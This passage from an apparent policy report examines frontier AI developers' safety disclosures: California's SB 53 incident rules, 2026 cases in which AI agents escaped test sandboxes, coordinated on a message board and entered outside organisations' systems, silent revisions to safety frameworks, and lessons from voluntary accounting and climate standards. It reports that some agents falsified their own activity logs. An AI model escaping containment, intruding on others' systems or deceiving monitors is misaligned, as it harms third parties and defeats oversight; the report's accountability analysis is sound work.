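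A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. After a follow-up question, Google added that it had run additional safety evaluations and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch. Seven days after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update.

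That inference is reasonable but unproven. If it is correct, Google had a new frontier model in public use for a week without a report and pointed to tests of an older model. SB 53 requires a report for substantially modified models as well as new ones, so the late report could also have violated the law.

A company can substantially improve a model's performance without replacing the underlying model, for instance by giving it more time to reason. Google's framework triggers testing based on performance, so keeping the old model would not exempt Google from testing. The jump from 31.1% overstates the update's effect because that score is for ordinary Gemini 3 Pro, and the earlier version of Deep Think would be a fairer comparison. If Google ran the additional evaluations, it may well have kept its promise to test, and the remaining complaint is that nobody outside the company could see the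 results.

SB 53 doesn't fully settle when a modified model needs a new report, because it leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial enough. A critic therefore has to apply the developer's own definition, often without knowing what changed.

### Who disclosed the 2026 incidents

Incident reporting at frontier developers had its first serious trial in the spring and summer of 2026, when AI models entered outside organisations' computer systems during tests. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly published reports on how hackers and propagandists misused their models, whereas the 2026 incidents concerned what the models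 did during the companies' own work.

| Incident | First public account | Details made public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents took over a German website in May | Reuters, in September | OpenAI had not disclosed the incident |
| OpenAI agents entered Hugging Face's systems in July | Hugging Face, on July 16 | Accounts from both companies, then an outside investigation |
| Claude models entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests | Anthropic, from July | Three affected organisations at first; four incidents in all |
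| A Meta model gained access to an outside organisation's systems | Meta, soon after OpenAI | Less than for the OpenAI case |
| Agents built on Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted without permission on July 25–28 | The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the tests | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |

The Hugging Face case is the best documented. Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and tools, detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It then published an account that mentioned more than 17,000 automated actions. OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing only days later, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It said that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were involved. A day before, it had disclosed a separate escape by another unreleased model. OpenAI disclosed its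 connection to the attack fairly quickly after discovering it, but Hugging Face gave the first warning.

In late August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published an outside investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in five days. Few company disclosures have contained this much detail about what AI systems did.

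The investigation covered much less of what OpenAI did. OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company had investigated the incident and fixed the problem. Readers can therefore learn how many agents took part in the attack but not whether OpenAI responded properly to its early warnings.

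State attorneys general are pursuing some of those questions. Several states wrote to OpenAI in August that the company had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The coalition argued that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general also announced an investigation. These officials are relying on general powers to demand information after the event, because the state with a reporting law in force had concluded that the law didn't require a report.

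### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident", which it defines as any of the following:

1. someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or injury
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
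4. a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit such deception

The first three apply only after harm has occurred. An attack on one company's servers will also rarely meet the law's high bar for "catastrophic". Legislators chose this narrow scope, amending the bill to limit some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The San Francisco Public Press reported in September 2025 that lawmakers had also weakened a duty to report hacking.

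At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That is clearly right for the first three categories, since nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale, but it is less clear for the fourth.

The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception against the developer. OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking, so the exclusion does not apply, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. According to Mission Local, the outside investigation found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at monitoring. Those findings came out about two weeks after Snow testified. The state could still reasonably decide that the incident did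 not materially increase catastrophic risk, a phrase the law does not define, but it has not publicly explained which part of the definition the incident failed to meet.

A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That aim is sensible, because trivial reports could overwhelm officials, but it doesn't explain why a developer should not have to report its models escaping a test environment and breaking into another company. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California still needs, among other things, to get enough information on serious incidents to the government.

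In August, OpenAI asked California to widen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could defeat an outside party's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would probably cover the Hugging Face attack but might not cover an escape that harmed no third party, even though regulators would want to know about it. The wording quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* refers to monitoring, which is useful to the state only if developers must then report what they find.

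SB 53 therefore did not require most of the 2026 disclosures. They are good evidence that some developers will publish embarrassing information without being legally required to, at least when a victim or journalist might publish it first. They can't show that SB 53 works, and developers could have complied fully even if the Office of Emergency Services had received no reports.

### The bias in the evidence

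Outsiders see only the failures that leave a public trace. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe their record of the 2026 incidents as "selected by disclosure", so they do not use it to estimate how often such incidents occur. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems and was confident enough to publish it, but a small business might not have noticed or published a similar intrusion.

A lack of disclosed incidents is weak evidence that a developer's AI is safe. In July, KQED warned that the lack of disclosures from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers didn't mean they had had no incidents. Meta disclosed an incident within days. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

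The UK AI Security Institute's figures are unusual because they include the tests in which nothing went wrong. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this rate doesn't apply to developers' own tests or to ordinary use. One company disclosed four incidents and another disclosed one, but readers can't estimate even a rough rate from these counts unless the companies also publish how many tests they ran.

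Openness also distorts comparisons, because developers that publish more give critics more to check. The Midas Project based its case about GPT-5.3-Codex partly on a note in OpenAI's system card. If OpenAI had published a vaguer framework and no system card, critics would have had almost nothing to compare. OpenAI scored highest in Wang and colleagues' study and appears in more of these disputes than any other developer. Apple scored lowest and appears in none, partly because it is less active at the frontier and partly because it has published little that critics could hold against it.

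A simple count of alleged violations would therefore penalise the developers that disclose the most. Suppose developer A has made 20 commitments whose triggers outsiders can observe, and critics find three broken. Developer B has made two such commitments, and critics find neither broken. A's failure rate is 15% and B's is zero, but two kept commitments are very weak evidence of B's reliability.

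The fairer method is to choose a period and check every observable event in it that triggers a promise, including events nobody has complained about. For each one, the reader records whether the developer kept its promise, broke it, or left no public evidence either way. Watchdog groups tend to publish only the broken promises, so the reader will usually have to find the kept ones independently. Promises with no public evidence need their own category. Counting them as kept would reward a developer for publishing nothing, but some secrecy is legitimate, so they shouldn't be counted as broken either.

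## Tracking changes to published safety frameworks

xAI and Naver have dropped two of the commitments that outsiders could check most easily. xAI had said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test, but in June 2026 it replaced this limit with general criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Naver had aimed to evaluate its systems every three months, but a week after xAI's change it replaced this schedule with assessments before and after launch. Naver mentioned in a press release that it was replacing its old performance-based criterion. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), the first systematic study of how developers revise their safety frameworks, xAI published no account of its changes.

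If a developer can change a commitment without anyone noticing, outsiders can't rely on it. Suppose xAI now released a model that lied 60% of the time on MASK. An auditor using the current framework would have no limit to test the model against. Only someone who had kept the December 2025 version would know that xAI had recently promised not to deploy such a model.

A silent revision is a material change to a published commitment that the developer does not identify in its own account of the revision. The term describes what the public can see, regardless of the developer's motive.

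### How to compare two versions

Comparing the two texts requires a saved copy of each, because version numbers are unreliable. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version number. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected spelling. But in March 2025 Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with another version 1.1, which no longer covered models that match but do not exceed the capabilities of existing frontier models.

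Next, the reader lists every commitment in the older text and looks for its counterpart in the newer one. A commitment is any sentence in which the company says what it does, will do or may do. The reader codes each one as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved to another document, then codes any commitment found only in the newer text as added.

In Zhu's codebook, a change is material only if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firmly the company binds itself, what it will disclose, or what follows from a result. Changing "will" to "aim to", or "aim to" to "may", counts as a weakening. A commitment that becomes stronger in one respect and weaker in another also counts as weakened.

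Finally, the reader turns to the developer's account of the revision, which may be a change log, an announcement or a marked-up copy, and checks whether someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

Meta's change log discloses one of the most important changes to its framework, which weakened a commitment. Meta used to promise not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, and it can now release one if safeguards reduce the risk enough. The log gives both the old rule, "Do not release", and the new one, "Deploy with mitigations".

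Microsoft only partly announced one of its changes. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve months. In its change log, Microsoft mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the new schedule is slower.

In its 2023 safety framework, OpenAI said it would continue to give outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. The 2025 version instead lets OpenAI decide whether to use outside evaluators, and this change is not among the 12 items in its change log.

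### The silent revision rate

Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks of 12 developers, of which seven had published at least two versions. The study traced 710 commitment instances across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. Four of the pairs were xAI's, which had no account to compare with the changes, so the silent revision rate covers the other eight. It comes in a strict and a lenient form:

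- strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Google DeepMind made 32 material changes when it updated its safety framework from version 2.0 to 3.0 in September 2025. Google announced 8 of them, partly announced 11 and did not announce 13. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is 24/32, or 75%. The lenient rate, which leaves them out, is 13/32, or 41%.

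Google titled its announcement "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework" and said it had "sharpened" its definitions. By Zhu's coding, the revision weakened 17 commitments, strengthened seven and added eight. Google didn't fully announce any of the 17 weakenings. One of them concerned the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old text gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of reaching the threshold, while the new text refers only to "historical rates".

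Across the eight pairs, 252 of 392 material changes (64%) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. The gap comes from 134 changes (34%) that developers only partly announced, pointing to the right part of the framework without saying what had changed there. Developers fully announced the remaining 140 changes (36%).

| Revision | Date of new version | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
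|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | April 2025 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
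| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | July 2026 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | February 2025 to June 2026 | None | 88 | Undefined | Undefined |

A longer explanation doesn't necessarily tell readers more about what changed. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to 14,274 words, yet its strict rate of silent changes was higher than that of Google DeepMind's 358-word list of six items for version 3.1. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave fewer changes silent (a rank correlation of −0.58), but the correlation almost disappears, at −0.13, when the number of items is divided by the number of material changes. Lists did only slightly better than narratives, with a strict rate of 61% against 70%, and with eight revisions that gap could easily be chance.

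### The direction of the changes

Excluding additions, 75% of the material changes that Zhu traced weakened, removed or moved a commitment. The rule on mixed changes raises this figure slightly, and it is 70% without those changes. The frameworks did not necessarily become weaker overall, because developers also added 173 commitments, including 57 in Meta's 2026 revision.

Developers were less open about weakening their frameworks than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings were more likely to be silent in seven of the eight revisions, although some of these comparisons include only two or four strengthenings.

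On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears. Developers left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings altogether, but they more often described weakenings too vaguely for a reader to tell what had happened.

#### Compartmentalised knowledge or decoupling

Zhu considers two explanations for the silence. One comes from sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a specialised organisation, each department knows its own part, and nobody sees all the changes together. The people who write a change log describe the changes they intended and miss individual commitments that also changed. This could easily explain why developers describe a revision theme by theme.

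The other explanation is decoupling, which Meyer and Rowan described as a gap between an organisation's stated policy and its practice. An organisation that wants to look responsible will advertise the commitments it adds and say less about those it loosens.

Weakenings are less visible than strengthenings. Decoupling predicts this difference, while compartmentalised knowledge gives no reason to expect it, so the difference favours decoupling. It doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead. Zhu notes that the people who write change logs may simply be enthusiastic about their new measures. A policy team could also sincerely see a looser rule as an improvement and describe it as "more flexible", which would produce the vague wording found in the data.

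#### How reliable the numbers are

No human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who also wrote the codebook and settled the disputed cases. Claude models helped with the first coding and repeated it as a check. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the developers in the study.

The coders mostly agreed on whether a change was material and in which direction it went, but agreed much less on how well the developer had announced it. Two Claude models coded a sample of 50 changes and unchanged commitments, and their agreement scores with Zhu were 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum even for tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

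When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on judgement, and its margin of error of about five points doesn't account for that. Both rates also depend on the unit of counting. If a whole section counts as announced whenever the developer announced any change in it, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

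The 64% rate has no comparison group, so nobody knows whether it is unusually high. It may be just as high among companies that revise their privacy policies. The rate also weights every material change equally, so a slower schedule for discussing the framework counts as much as dropping a promise to pause development.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic publishes more about its revisions than any other developer in the study. For five of the eight revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it published a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Zhu examined the change from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, four of which weakened the policy. The redline marked all five, but Anthropic's two written summaries fully announced only three. Anthropic described the revision as "mostly clarificatory" in its change log, reproduced in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*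 (2026). A redline is therefore useful for checking a developer's own description of its changes.

Anthropic published no redline for version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the policy's largest revision. Of the 86 material changes, 58 were silent on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to record the differences from the previous version in its change log. The two-sentence entry for version 3.0 calls the update a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement for a summary. A redline of a complete rewrite would probably have been unreadable, but Anthropic could have listed the commitments it dropped.

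Anthropic was open about the most important change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now commits to delaying development or deployment in two situations: when it has clear evidence that it leads the field with a highly capable model, and when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are not yet as good.

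#### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement that its capability thresholds turned out to be far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

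Politics was another reason. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they moved slowly and prioritised competitiveness and growth. Without their help, the company thought it might be unable to meet its own requirements for more capable models. It cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined those requirements in a way that made them easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

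The new policy also describes a collective action problem in which, if Anthropic paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and the world might become less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

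Anthropic acknowledges that when it wrote the original policy, it expected some of the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company to put in place alone. It was counting on governments to help by the time those safeguards were needed. Readers of the old policy needed to know how heavily the commitment depended on that help.

#### What the announcement left out

Anthropic's explanation omits several smaller changes. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to maintain a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards. Zhu did not find this promise in version 3.0, or any mention of its removal in Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic also moved its plans for security audits to its separate compliance framework without announcing the change. The move may make the audits easier to enforce, but the new wording is less detailed.

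An earlier change to the pause commitment attracted less attention. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the scaling of its models, or delaying their deployment, whenever it couldn't comply with the required safety procedures. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and allowed its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy to approve interim measures. Zhu coded this as a silent weakening. In the change log for version 2.0, Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

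#### Should developers revise their promises at all?

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should judge changes to a safety policy on their merits, because a presumption against any change makes people afraid to admit mistakes. It adds that a promise based on a bad test or an impossible safeguard helps nobody. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* similarly argues that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. But it also raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

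In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance, but argues that the company still broke promises people had relied on. In a follow-up post, he adds that readers ultimately have to trust Anthropic because it can change the policy at any time.

Both sides have a point, and neither can judge a revision on its merits without a clear record of what changed. The timing also matters, because developers that loosen commitments as their models approach the relevant thresholds provide evidence for the view that safety frameworks are an easy way to gain a good reputation. Anthropic said it was restructuring its policy before it reached the higher levels. It had made a smaller change of this kind in May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, when it narrowed its security standard to no longer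 cover sophisticated insiders, according to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026). That revision came with a redline and an explanation, so readers could at least object to it.

However, version 3.0 added a requirement to publish detailed risk reports every three to six months, a burden that a company interested only in its reputation would probably avoid.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

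California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. If they make a material modification, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, points out that the law doesn't define "material modification".

The EU Code calls for signatories to assess their frameworks at least every 12 months. Zhu notes that they must include a change log with each update, explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days.

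xAI's revision of June 30, 2026 looks like a test of these rules. Zhu counted 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened, removed or moved a commitment, and found no account from xAI. If the revision was a material modification under SB 53, xAI had to publish a justification by July 30.

A developer can comply and still leave readers unsure what changed in its framework, because a justification explains why the framework changed but need not list the changes. For example, "We updated our thresholds to reflect the latest science" is a justification, but it omits which thresholds moved and whether they now trigger action earlier or later. The EU's wording is somewhat better because it covers how the framework changed, but a line as general as Microsoft's on its "update cadence" might satisfy it.

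There is no sign yet that SB 53 has made revisions easier to follow. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after. Eight revisions are too few to estimate the law's effect.

#### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes an enumeration duty that would require developers to list each material change to a commitment and whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. The list for version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework would have had 32 entries. In one, Google would have had to disclose that it weakened a commitment by removing the figure from its threshold for AI research.

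Listing the changes would take a developer little work, since its staff have both versions and know what they meant to change. A company could still revise a bad rule. The harder problem is that the developer would decide which changes are material and which weaken the framework. Anthropic, for example, would probably not have labelled four of its changes in version 3.1 as weakenings. Readers could still use the list to find the changes, even if they disputed a label.

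Zhu says a redline would automatically satisfy the duty. That seems too generous, because a redline marks trivial and important edits alike, and neither the redline nor Anthropic's summaries stated the direction of two of the five changes in version 3.1. A regulator should therefore ask for both a redline and a list of changes.

Developers would also have to keep the old versions online. Anthropic's compliance framework has a change log covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from the website that hosted them, so readers can't check the log. Anthropic keeps a much better record of changes to its safety roadmap, a set of public goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the original wording of each former goal, its target date, its status and the date it left the roadmap.

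The EU's AI Office can start measuring silent revisions without a new law, because signatories already send it each framework update and change log. Outside researchers can help by stating which version of a framework they scored and scoring it again after a revision.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company reported preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its Astra model might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI also said it was applying tougher safeguards and had paused some training, so the new text may well be stricter. To find out, readers will need to compare it with the 2025 version, starting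 with what OpenAI promised to do when a model became "Critical".

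## Telling serious adopters from nominal ones: evidence from voluntary standards in other fields

Dated promises and saved copies can show what a developer did, but not whether it did so because of a reporting standard. A company that signs a code and then publishes good model reports might have published the same reports without signing. Researchers in accounting, environmental policy and corporate governance have worked on this problem for decades, because companies also choose which standards to adopt in those areas.

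Because companies choose whether to join a voluntary standard, it is hard to tell from comparing adopters with non-adopters what the standard itself changed. If careful companies are the ones that join, adopters will disclose more than non-adopters even if joining changes nothing. Statisticians call this selection, and it can also hide a real effect. Companies with bad records may join to repair their reputations, and they could still look worse than companies that never joined even if the standard helped them.

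### Separating selection from effect

Suppose a researcher scores developers' safety disclosures out of 100, before and after some of them adopt a standard. These average scores are invented:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 60 | 72 | +12 |
| Non-adopters | 40 | 47 | +7 |
| Gap | 20 | 25 | +5 |

The standard's promoters could point out that adopters now score 25 points higher. But they already led by 20 points before adopting anything. The promoters could say instead that adopters improved by 12 points, but non-adopters improved by 7 without the standard, perhaps because customers had started asking everyone for more information. Subtracting one change from the other gives the difference in differences:

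(72 − 60) − (47 − 40) = 5 points

This is a better estimate of the effect, but it assumes that adopters would have improved by the same 7 points if they hadn't adopted the standard. An earlier round of scores can test that assumption. If the gap was 15 points in a round one year before the "before" scores, it was already growing by five points a year, and the standard may have had no effect. The estimate can also be too low if non-adopters copied ideas from the adopters' reports, because some of their 7 points then came from the standard.

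Nobody can do this calculation yet for the EU's Code of Practice. The 2025 transparency index mostly measured disclosures from before the Code existed, so at best it provides a baseline.

### Label adopters and serious adopters

International accounting standards, known as IAS and later IFRS, gave researchers a much larger set of adopters. Many companies adopted them voluntarily before the EU made them compulsory in 2005. The hope was that clearer accounts would make a company's shares easier to trade (more liquid) and lower its cost of capital, the return that investors demand. Traders want a wider gap between the buying and selling price when they suspect that the other side knows more about the company. Better reporting should reduce that suspicion and narrow the gap.

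Accounting standards leave companies a lot of discretion, so Daske, Hail and colleagues (2013), in *Adopting a Label*, expected some companies to adopt them mostly in name and change very little, and others to switch as part of a wider effort to become more transparent. They called the two groups "label" and "serious" adopters. To sort companies, they looked for changes around the time of the switch in each company's incentives to report well, its actual reporting behaviour, and the outside environment it reported to. A company that had begun to need foreign investors, for example, would have a stronger incentive to report well.

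When companies adopted the standards voluntarily, their liquidity and cost of capital often didn't change on average. But that average included both serious adoptions, which were associated with higher liquidity and a lower cost of capital, and label adoptions, which were associated with neither. Daske and colleagues found the same split when they classified companies around the time adoption became compulsory.

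A label adopter resembles an AI developer that accepts a standard and then gives little detail on the required items. Serious adopters differed in that something besides the label changed at about the same time. Companies that are changing their incentives and reporting together might have gained the same benefits under their old national standards, and Daske and colleagues warn against crediting the gains to the new standards alone.

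#### The dispute over what caused the gains

Other evidence suggests selection too. According to CFA Institute's *Early Adopters of IFRS Signal Commitment to Quality Financial Reporting* (2017), the benefits in 16 countries went mainly to companies that had adopted early, and no benefit followed compulsory adoption. On that reading, investors took early adoption as a sign that a company was serious, and companies that waited until the law required adoption could no longer send that signal.

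Leuz (2015), in *EAA PhD Forum 2015 Presentation*, pointed out that voluntary adopters gained in the year when the standards became compulsory for everyone else. Those companies already used the standards, so a change in their own accounting can't explain the gain. Governments may have begun enforcing reporting rules more strictly that year, or investors may have found it easier to compare the early adopters with other companies.

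Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013) examined the enforcement explanation and found that liquidity rose, on average, only in five EU countries that had also substantially strengthened enforcement. Bonsall, Muller and Yu dispute this in *The Liquidity Effects of IFRS Adoption* (2024). They reproduced the earlier result with the earlier method, but when they used a different method and a narrower period, 2005 to 2007, they also found gains in EU countries that hadn't changed their enforcement. The gains were about three times as large for companies whose shares were the most expensive to trade as for those whose shares were the cheapest to trade, as one would expect if the standards helped most where investors knew least. They found only weak evidence of any benefit outside the EU.

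So the standards themselves may well have done some good. But Bonsall and colleagues studied compulsory adoption, so their results don't undermine the difference that Daske and colleagues found between serious and nominal voluntary adopters.

### Publishing the harmless items

Environmental reporting is closer to AI safety reporting, because in both, the information a company would most like to leave out is about harm. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) studied when companies publish relatively harmless figures and leave out the damaging ones. They used data from 2004 to 2007 on 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries.

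Their measure is simple enough to borrow. It is the share of relevant environmental indicators that a company publishes, minus the share of its total environmental damage that those indicators account for. In an example from a pre-publication version by Marquis and Toffel, a railroad produces 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%, but those 22 account for only 51% of the damage it does. Its score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30, which is positive because its disclosures make it look more open than it is. The score would be negative for a company that published only its worst pollutants, and zero for one that published everything or nothing.

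To estimate the damage, Marquis and Toffel used a model from Trucost, a research company. Trucost split each company's revenue by industry, estimated how much pollution that revenue would normally produce in each industry, and multiplied the amount of each pollutant by an estimate of its cost to society.

Marquis and Toffel found that heavier polluters were less selective in what they disclosed. A company whose environmental performance was one standard deviation worse was less selective by nearly half a standard deviation. They argue that heavy polluters attract more attention from regulators and activists, and so are more likely to be caught. Two other results support this explanation: heavy polluters were even less selective in countries with more environmental groups and in countries with stronger civil liberties, though neither factor made much difference to companies in general. Companies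 that also listed their shares on a foreign stock exchange were less selective too. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, attribute this to managers absorbing the stricter norms of openness that come with such listings.

The average score was −0.106 for companies with a foreign listing and −0.051 for those without. Both are below zero, so companies in both groups leaned slightly, on average, toward publishing their more damaging indicators. Part of the main result may come from how the score is calculated. A steelmaker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions gets a low score, because those emissions are most of the damage it does. Heavy polluters with one dominant and widely discussed pollutant could therefore score as candid without being especially open. Marquis and Toffel controlled for industry, which reduces this problem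 but probably doesn't remove it.

#### Choosing the easy categories

In climate reporting, some companies have endorsed a whole standard and then answered the easier parts. In 2017, the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) published voluntary recommendations on what companies should tell investors about climate risk, covering governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. A company can answer the questions on governance and risk management by describing its committees and procedures, but strategy and metrics require it to disclose how exposed it is.

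Bingler, Kraus and Leippold (2022), in *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, used more than 17,000 hand-labelled sentences to train a language model, ClimateBERT, to find relevant passages in annual reports and sort them into the four categories. Their summary for investors describes an early version covering more than 800 companies that supported the recommendations. The amount of information in these categories rose by only about 1.9 percentage points between 2017 and 2020, mostly in governance and risk management. The researchers suspected that many companies had simply rearranged what they already published.

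In this form of partial adoption, a company answers some questions and leaves others blank. Every company in the sample could still truthfully say that it supported the standard. This evidence suggests that the serious supporters were those that wrote about strategy and metrics.

But Bingler and colleagues compared supporters only with their own past, so they couldn't tell whether the 1.9-point change was larger or smaller than at other companies. Hejrani made that comparison for American companies in *Climate Reporting Based on Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) Framework*, using a difference-in-differences calculation on annual reports from 2011 to 2023. After 2017, supporters increased their disclosures significantly more than non-supporters did, both in total and on governance, strategy and risk management. Share prices also reacted positively when supporters disclosed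 more but not when non-supporters did, which suggests that investors didn't regard the supporters' disclosures as empty.

Hejrani found that supporters did no better than other companies on metrics and targets, which fits the more sceptical view. Supporters may have been cherry-picking, but Hejrani suggests a more charitable explanation, that other rules already required many American companies to report emissions, so the recommendations could add little.

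Even this design doesn't rule out selection effects. The recommendations came out for all companies at once, but each company chose whether to support them, and those planning to disclose more about climate had more reason to do so. The difference between supporters and non-supporters also varied by industry. Financial companies that supported the TCFD disclosed about twice as much as those that didn't, while in the energy sector supporters disclosed slightly less than non-supporters.

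In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) turned from how much companies wrote to how specific it was. Their cheap talk index is the share of a company's climate commitments that contain nothing specific. They applied it to 14,584 annual reports from 1,543 large companies and reported that commitments grew by nearly 20% between 2010 and 2020, while vague commitments grew by almost 80% relative to specific ones. Companies that supported the TCFD had more cheap talk, while companies targeted by Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses particular companies about their climate plans, had less.

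Hejrani found that supporters wrote more, and Bingler and colleagues found that supporters' commitments were vaguer. Both findings can be true, and AI disclosures could easily follow the same pattern, with longer model reports containing fewer checkable promises.

#### What top-rated reports left out

A company can also cover every topic and still leave out its worst news. The Global Reporting Initiative, which publishes a widely used standard for sustainability reports, used to grade reports by how much of the standard they covered. The top grade was A, or A+ if an outside party had also checked the report. *Sustainability Reports as Simulacra?* (Boiral, 2013) compared 23 reports with those grades from energy and mining companies, about 2,700 pages in total, with an independent search of news about the same companies. The search found 116 significant negative events, and about 90% of them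 were missing from the reports.

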